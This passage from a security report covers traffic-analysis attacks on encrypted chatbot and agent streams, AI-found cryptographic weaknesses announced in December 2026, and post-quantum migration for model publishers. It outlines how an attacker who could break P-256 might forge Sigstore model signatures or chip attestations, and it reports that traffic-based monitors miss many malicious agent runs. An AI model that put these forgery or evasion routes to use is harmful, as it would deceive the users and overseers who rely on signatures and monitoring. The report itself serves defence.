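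Small differences in score matter when the topic is rare, so padding can help even if it only lowers the score to 93%. In the main test, the version of GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's cloud scored 93.4%, and at 10% recall only 2.3% of the flags would have been right. Microsoft's judgement that padding made the attack impractical is therefore reasonable for a single conversation and the classifiers of 2025.

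### Who adopted them

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and others never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text of varying length, and Mistral adds a similar one called "p". Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider with such a defence, turn off streaming or use a VPN, which sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A VPN hides the chatbot's address from the local network but doesn't necessarily hide the pattern of packet sizes.

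A provider's fix may not reach people who use its model through another company's app. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. An app built on a protected API receives the padded or grouped tokens on its own server, unpacks them and often streams them to the user one by one. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot like this on GPT-4o and could tell which of ten medical topics a conversation was about 92% of the time, compared with 73% when they watched the API traffic directly. App developers therefore have to add their own padding, which popular web frameworks didn't support.

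### What padding each token doesn't hide

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model or a simple rule guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Correct guesses go out together, so the number of tokens in each message depends on how predictable the text is. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to work out which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. When the models' answers varied little, they were right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding. When they reworded the questions, the best results were between 19% and 40%, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

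Padding every token to the same length doesn't solve this, because a message with three tokens is still bigger than a message with one. Wei and colleagues reduced the attack to chance only by padding the text in every message to 1,024 bytes, which multiplied the text's size by 230. That figure leaves out the other data sent with the text. Zhang and colleagues measured 102 bytes of it per token in DeepSeek's chatbot, so its messages would become about 11 times as big. A 300-token answer would take up about 340 KB, roughly as much as a photograph on a web page. One user would hardly notice the increase, but it would matter to a provider sending a billion answers a day.

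### Agents leave larger traces

An AI agent calls tools, waits for results and then calls the model again, and each kind of step has its own timing pattern. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise 50 agents from encrypted traffic, and it was right 87% of the time. The researchers then guessed people's occupations from the agents those people used. The correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 69% of the 49 real participants, compared with 25% by chance.

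Running an agent on one's own computer doesn't prevent this kind of leak if the agent searches the web. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that such agents visit 70 to 140 domains. The team used the addresses and timing of the visits to recover over 73% of the purpose and subject knowledge in users' prompts, by its own measure of similarity.

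In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested traffic analysis on teams of agents in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. An observer could identify a team's task from ten kinds with about 85% accuracy, or 67% to 78% after seeing only one agent's traffic. Accuracy was still 54% to 59% when the researchers excluded all size information to simulate perfect padding. However, every agent used the same small model, and the observer knew the ten kinds of task in advance. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the agents coordinated differently from those in the training data.

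Companies would like to use the same methods to detect harmful behavior by employees' agents without reading their messages, but the results so far are discouraging. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 209 agent runs, of which 20 were malicious. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but labeling every run harmless would also have been more than 90% accurate. Seven missed more than half of the malicious runs, often because an attack looked much like ordinary work. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds that a company would need to train a separate model for each agent and provider, and that the traffic still wouldn't show which program or person was responsible.

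## The December 2026 warning about public-key cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so other developers have to guess which of their own protections might fail.

### From research attacks to a government warning

Anthropic had shown in July that a model could do this kind of research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on two algorithms, at a cost of about $100,000 each.

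One was HAWK, a proposed signature method built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos found one in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years in a NIST competition, and no one had deployed it.

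The other attack was on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. It is 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, but it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, compared with about 2^33 blocks in the 140 GB model from the encryption example. Mythos generated the idea for the attack within a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

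On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the lattices used in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to replace methods that a large quantum computer would break. The main standards are ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said this result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the kind both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who came together that weekend, judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes both statements.

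Two days later, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US agencies added that these advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Many readers connected the warning with the lattice papers, but a US official said it concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

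Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They are withholding their methods. Both companies will migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and will finish the critical ones sooner.

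Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. According to a Turkish summary, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, Axios reported that the companies had not broken current encryption but thought they might be close to doing so, given enough computing power.

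### Which algorithms are in doubt

Most public-key systems now in use depend on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. RSA multiplies two large prime numbers. Elliptic-curve systems add a fixed point on a curve to itself k times, where k is the private key and the resulting point is the public key. On 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Curve25519, the best published attack for ordinary computers needs about 2^128 steps to find k, which is more than anyone can carry out.

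The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. His main evidence is a list of algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for. The list includes ordinary signatures and key exchange on every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. It also includes EdDSA, a signature method that usually runs on Curve25519, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of similar strength. RSA isn't on the list. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a faster quantum algorithm would hardly be urgent without a much better quantum computer to run it on.

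Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about drawing conclusions from the same list. The NSA had already chosen P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

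Hurst's objection removes most of the list's value as evidence, but Valsorda has other clues. The NSA also approved a way of combining ML-KEM with Curve25519 that it had previously advised against, apparently because it is already widely available. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* refers to a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely deployed public-key system with ordinary computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumes that a well-resourced state might now be able to break such a system, but it doesn't believe P-384 or RSA-4096 is at immediate risk.

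The browser makers' reactions are weaker evidence than they seem. Mozilla had not been told what the discoveries were, so it may have been relying on the same hints as everyone else. Google plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in Chrome, but not until 15 March 2027, according to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. Waiting three months would be reckless if Google knew criminals could already forge those signatures cheaply.

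The 256-bit curves are still the best guess. Moving to a larger curve would help if the attack only reduces the work by a fixed factor. For example, if both curves became 2^50 times easier to break, P-256 would take 2^78 steps, which a rich state might manage, and P-384 would take 2^142, which nobody could. But if the speedup grows with key length, P-384 might be breakable too. Valsorda accepts P-384 and RSA only as temporary substitutes for the post-quantum standards.

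### What protects AI assets

The tools described in earlier sections use a mixture of algorithms.

| Protection | Algorithm | On the NSA's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore signer's temporary key | P-256 | Yes |
| Sigstore certificate authority | P-384 | No |
| Sigstore transparency log | P-256, or Ed25519 (EdDSA on Curve25519) in the newer version | Yes |
| OMS signature with the publisher's own key | P-256, P-384 or P-521 | Only P-256 |
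| Intel TDX attestation | P-256 | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestation | P-384, with RSA-4096 certificates | No |
| NVIDIA H100 attestation | P-384 | No |
| TLS key exchange without ML-KEM | Usually Curve25519 or P-256 | Yes |
| Data key wrapped by a key management service | Usually AES-256 | No |

A large quantum computer would break every algorithm in the table except AES-256. The NSA's list is relevant to the more immediate danger, an attack that needs only ordinary computers.

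### Traffic that someone has already recorded

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack becomes practical. If a patient asked a chatbot about an illness in 2025 over a connection protected only by Curve25519, upgrading the server in 2027 won't protect that conversation. Weights sent between data centres are exposed in the same way if TLS is their only protection.

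TLS uses fresh keys for every connection, so an attacker has to break each recording separately. If each one takes a great deal of computing, the attacker will choose carefully which ones to break. A traffic-analysis classifier like the one in the Whisper Leak experiment could pick out conversations on a particular subject before the attacker decrypted any.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, reports that 73% of connections from browsers already use post-quantum key exchange, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. But only 18% of the websites' own servers support it. A prompt could therefore have post-quantum protection on its way to Cloudflare but not from there to the chatbot company.

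### Forged signatures on models

Attackers can't use forged signatures until they are able to make them, so previously recorded traffic isn't the problem. However, one broken signing key can be far more useful to an attacker than one decrypted conversation. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline as researchers narrow the path* (2026) lists root certificates and code-signing certificates among the most exposed keys, since an attacker can keep using one until somebody notices.

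If a publisher signs models with a P-256 key, an attacker who can break P-256 can calculate the private key from the public one. This has the same result as stealing the key, but storing the key in an HSM doesn't prevent it, and it leaves no sign of an intrusion in the logs.

Sigstore's temporary keys make the attack harder, but they don't prevent it. Suppose an attacker wants to pass off an altered model as IBM's:

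1. The attacker takes the certificate from one of IBM's real signature files and calculates the temporary private key that IBM discarded.
2. The attacker signs the altered model's manifest with that key.
3. The certificate was valid for only a few minutes, so the attacker also needs proof of a log entry from that time. For this, the attacker breaks the log's own key and signs a false entry with an old date.

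The attacker has broken two 256-bit keys and did not need to break the certificate authority's stronger P-384 key. A verifier that relies on the proof in the signature file would accept the model, but one that also checked the public log would find no matching entry.

Certificates for AI services carry a similar risk. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, found P-256 keys in the certificate chains of ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's API, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). If an attacker could forge a certificate for one of these services and intercept connections to it, users would send their prompts to the attacker. Post-quantum key exchange wouldn't stop this, because users would be exchanging keys with the attacker's server.

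### Forged statements from real chips

Breaking P-256 would damage Intel's attestation more than the TEE.fail attack did. TEE.fail needed physical access to a server to steal one processor's key. An attacker who could calculate P-256 private keys could recover the key behind Intel's root certificate from anywhere and use it to certify any number of fake processors as genuine.

A list of approved processors, which would help considerably against TEE.fail, would no longer be enough. A processor's certificate contains its public key and is usually sent with its attestation, so the attacker could calculate an approved machine's private key from it. The broker would then release the weights' data key to an impostor. NVIDIA's P-384 signature might still be secure, but TEE.fail showed that an attacker can present an attestation from a GPU in another computer.

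Intel can create a new root key, and brokers can stop trusting the old one. The processors are harder to fix, since each one also has to sign with a new algorithm. An H100's signing key is a P-384 key burned into the chip at the factory. Many chips also check their own firmware with a built-in public key that no software update can change. An attacker who can forge signatures under that key can install firmware that misreports what the machine is running. The NSA warned that such chips could need "costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

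### Why encrypted weight files are less exposed

AES has no public key from which to calculate the secret one, so someone who steals an encrypted model has to find a weakness in the cipher or try keys one by one. Even a perfect quantum computer would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key with the best known general method. The NSA's post-quantum suite therefore keeps AES-256, along with the hashes SHA-384 and SHA-512, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*.

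The July result doesn't change this. The attack is on a version of the cipher with three rounds removed, and it would need the victim to encrypt about 2^72 files of 140 GB each under the same key, with contents that the attacker chose.

The weak point is the TLS connection that carries the data key to or from the key service. A spy who copied the encrypted weights and recorded one such connection could break its encryption, read the data key and decrypt the whole model, even if the wrapping key never left its HSM.

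The same goes for systems that encrypt a data key with a temporary public key, as the Weight Custody Manifest does. If the key pair uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, someone who records the exchange could later recover the weights. Corvex already uses ML-KEM for this step.

### Migrating a model publisher

Suppose a publisher has released 200 models of 140 GB each and signed them with a P-256 key. It also keeps unreleased weights in the cloud, encrypted with AES-256, and sends them to customers' attested servers.

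The publisher starts with an inventory of every place it uses a public key. The NSA's six steps begin the same way, and iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* lists TLS, remote logins, certificates and code signing among the things to check. An AI company's inventory should also cover the connection to the key service, the attestation roots its key broker trusts and the public keys built into customers' verification software.

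Key exchange comes next, because every day of delay adds to what an eavesdropper can record. The usual choice is a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. The two computers agree on one secret with Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM, then derive the encryption key from both:

key = KDF(ML-KEM secret, Curve25519 secret)

KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs so that someone who knows only one of the secrets learns nothing useful about the key. The connection stays secret unless both methods fail, so it is still protected if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw. Hybrids need TLS 1.3, the current version, so the publisher has to upgrade older servers first. It should start with the key service, because one broken connection there can expose a whole model. If a data key was already sent over an older connection, the publisher should re-encrypt the weights with a new key.

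Then the publisher re-signs its old models. It first compares the files with the hashes in its own release records, because it shouldn't rely on the old signatures to decide which files are genuine. At 2 GB a second, hashing all 200 models takes just under four hours. It then signs each manifest with ML-DSA and gets a trusted timestamp for the new signature.

The publisher should also get a timestamp for the old P-256 signature. If forgery becomes easy in 2028, a timestamp from January 2027 will still be useful evidence that the signature existed by then. But the timestamp service must use a post-quantum signature, or an attacker could forge the date as well. This is the main difference from recovering after a key theft, when only the publisher's key is in doubt and other people's timestamps are still reliable.

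The new signatures take up very little space compared with a model. An ML-DSA-87 signature, the largest ML-DSA size, is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The ML-DSA-87 signature is still only about one 30-millionth the size of a 140 GB model.

Websites have a harder time. Cloudflare's *A look at the latest post-quantum signature standardization candidates* counts at least five signatures and two public keys in each new TLS connection. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest size, that comes to:

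5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

This is a lot of data to send before a small web page, so browser makers are waiting for Merkle Tree Certificates, a more compact design due in 2027, but model publishers have no reason to wait for it.

Finally, everyone who checks the models has to stop trusting the old key. As Hurst points out for certificates, adding a new root doesn't protect a client that still trusts the old one.

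| Keys the user's software trusts | Re-signed model | Forgery made with the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | Accepted if the old signature is still attached | Accepted |
| Old and new | Accepted | Accepted |
| New only | Accepted | Rejected |

The publisher has to stay in the middle row for a while to give users time to update, but no user is safe from forgeries until they reach the last row. Some users of open models will probably keep trusting the old key for years.

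### What the tools support

TLS is the easiest part to upgrade. Major browsers and OpenSSL already support the hybrid exchange, and 52% of the connections that Firefox starts now use it. However, Mozilla notes that no publicly trusted certificate authority offers post-quantum certificates yet, though a company can issue its own for internal servers.

With version 1.1 of the OMS tool, a publisher can move from P-256 to P-384 but can't sign with ML-DSA. Sigstore's data format has had codes for ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 since 2025, but its developers marked them as experimental. Keyless signatures won't be fully post-quantum until the signer's program, the certificate authority and the log have all changed.

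HSMs are further along. AWS's key management service began offering ML-DSA signatures in June 2025, and Thales and Entrust, two large HSM makers, added the post-quantum standards to their devices through firmware updates the same year. So a publisher can already create and protect an ML-DSA key. Until OMS supports ML-DSA, the publisher could release a separate ML-DSA signature on the manifest, but users would need another program to check it.

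Processors and GPUs will take longest. In 2025, the standard protocol that GPUs use to send attestation evidence gained support for ML-DSA, and so did Caliptra 2.0, an open chip security design backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Those changes help with new hardware but don't replace the key in an H100 that a customer already owns.

Hurst suggests that buyers ask a vendor to show them how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware. If that requires replacing the board, the buyers can still choose a different product.
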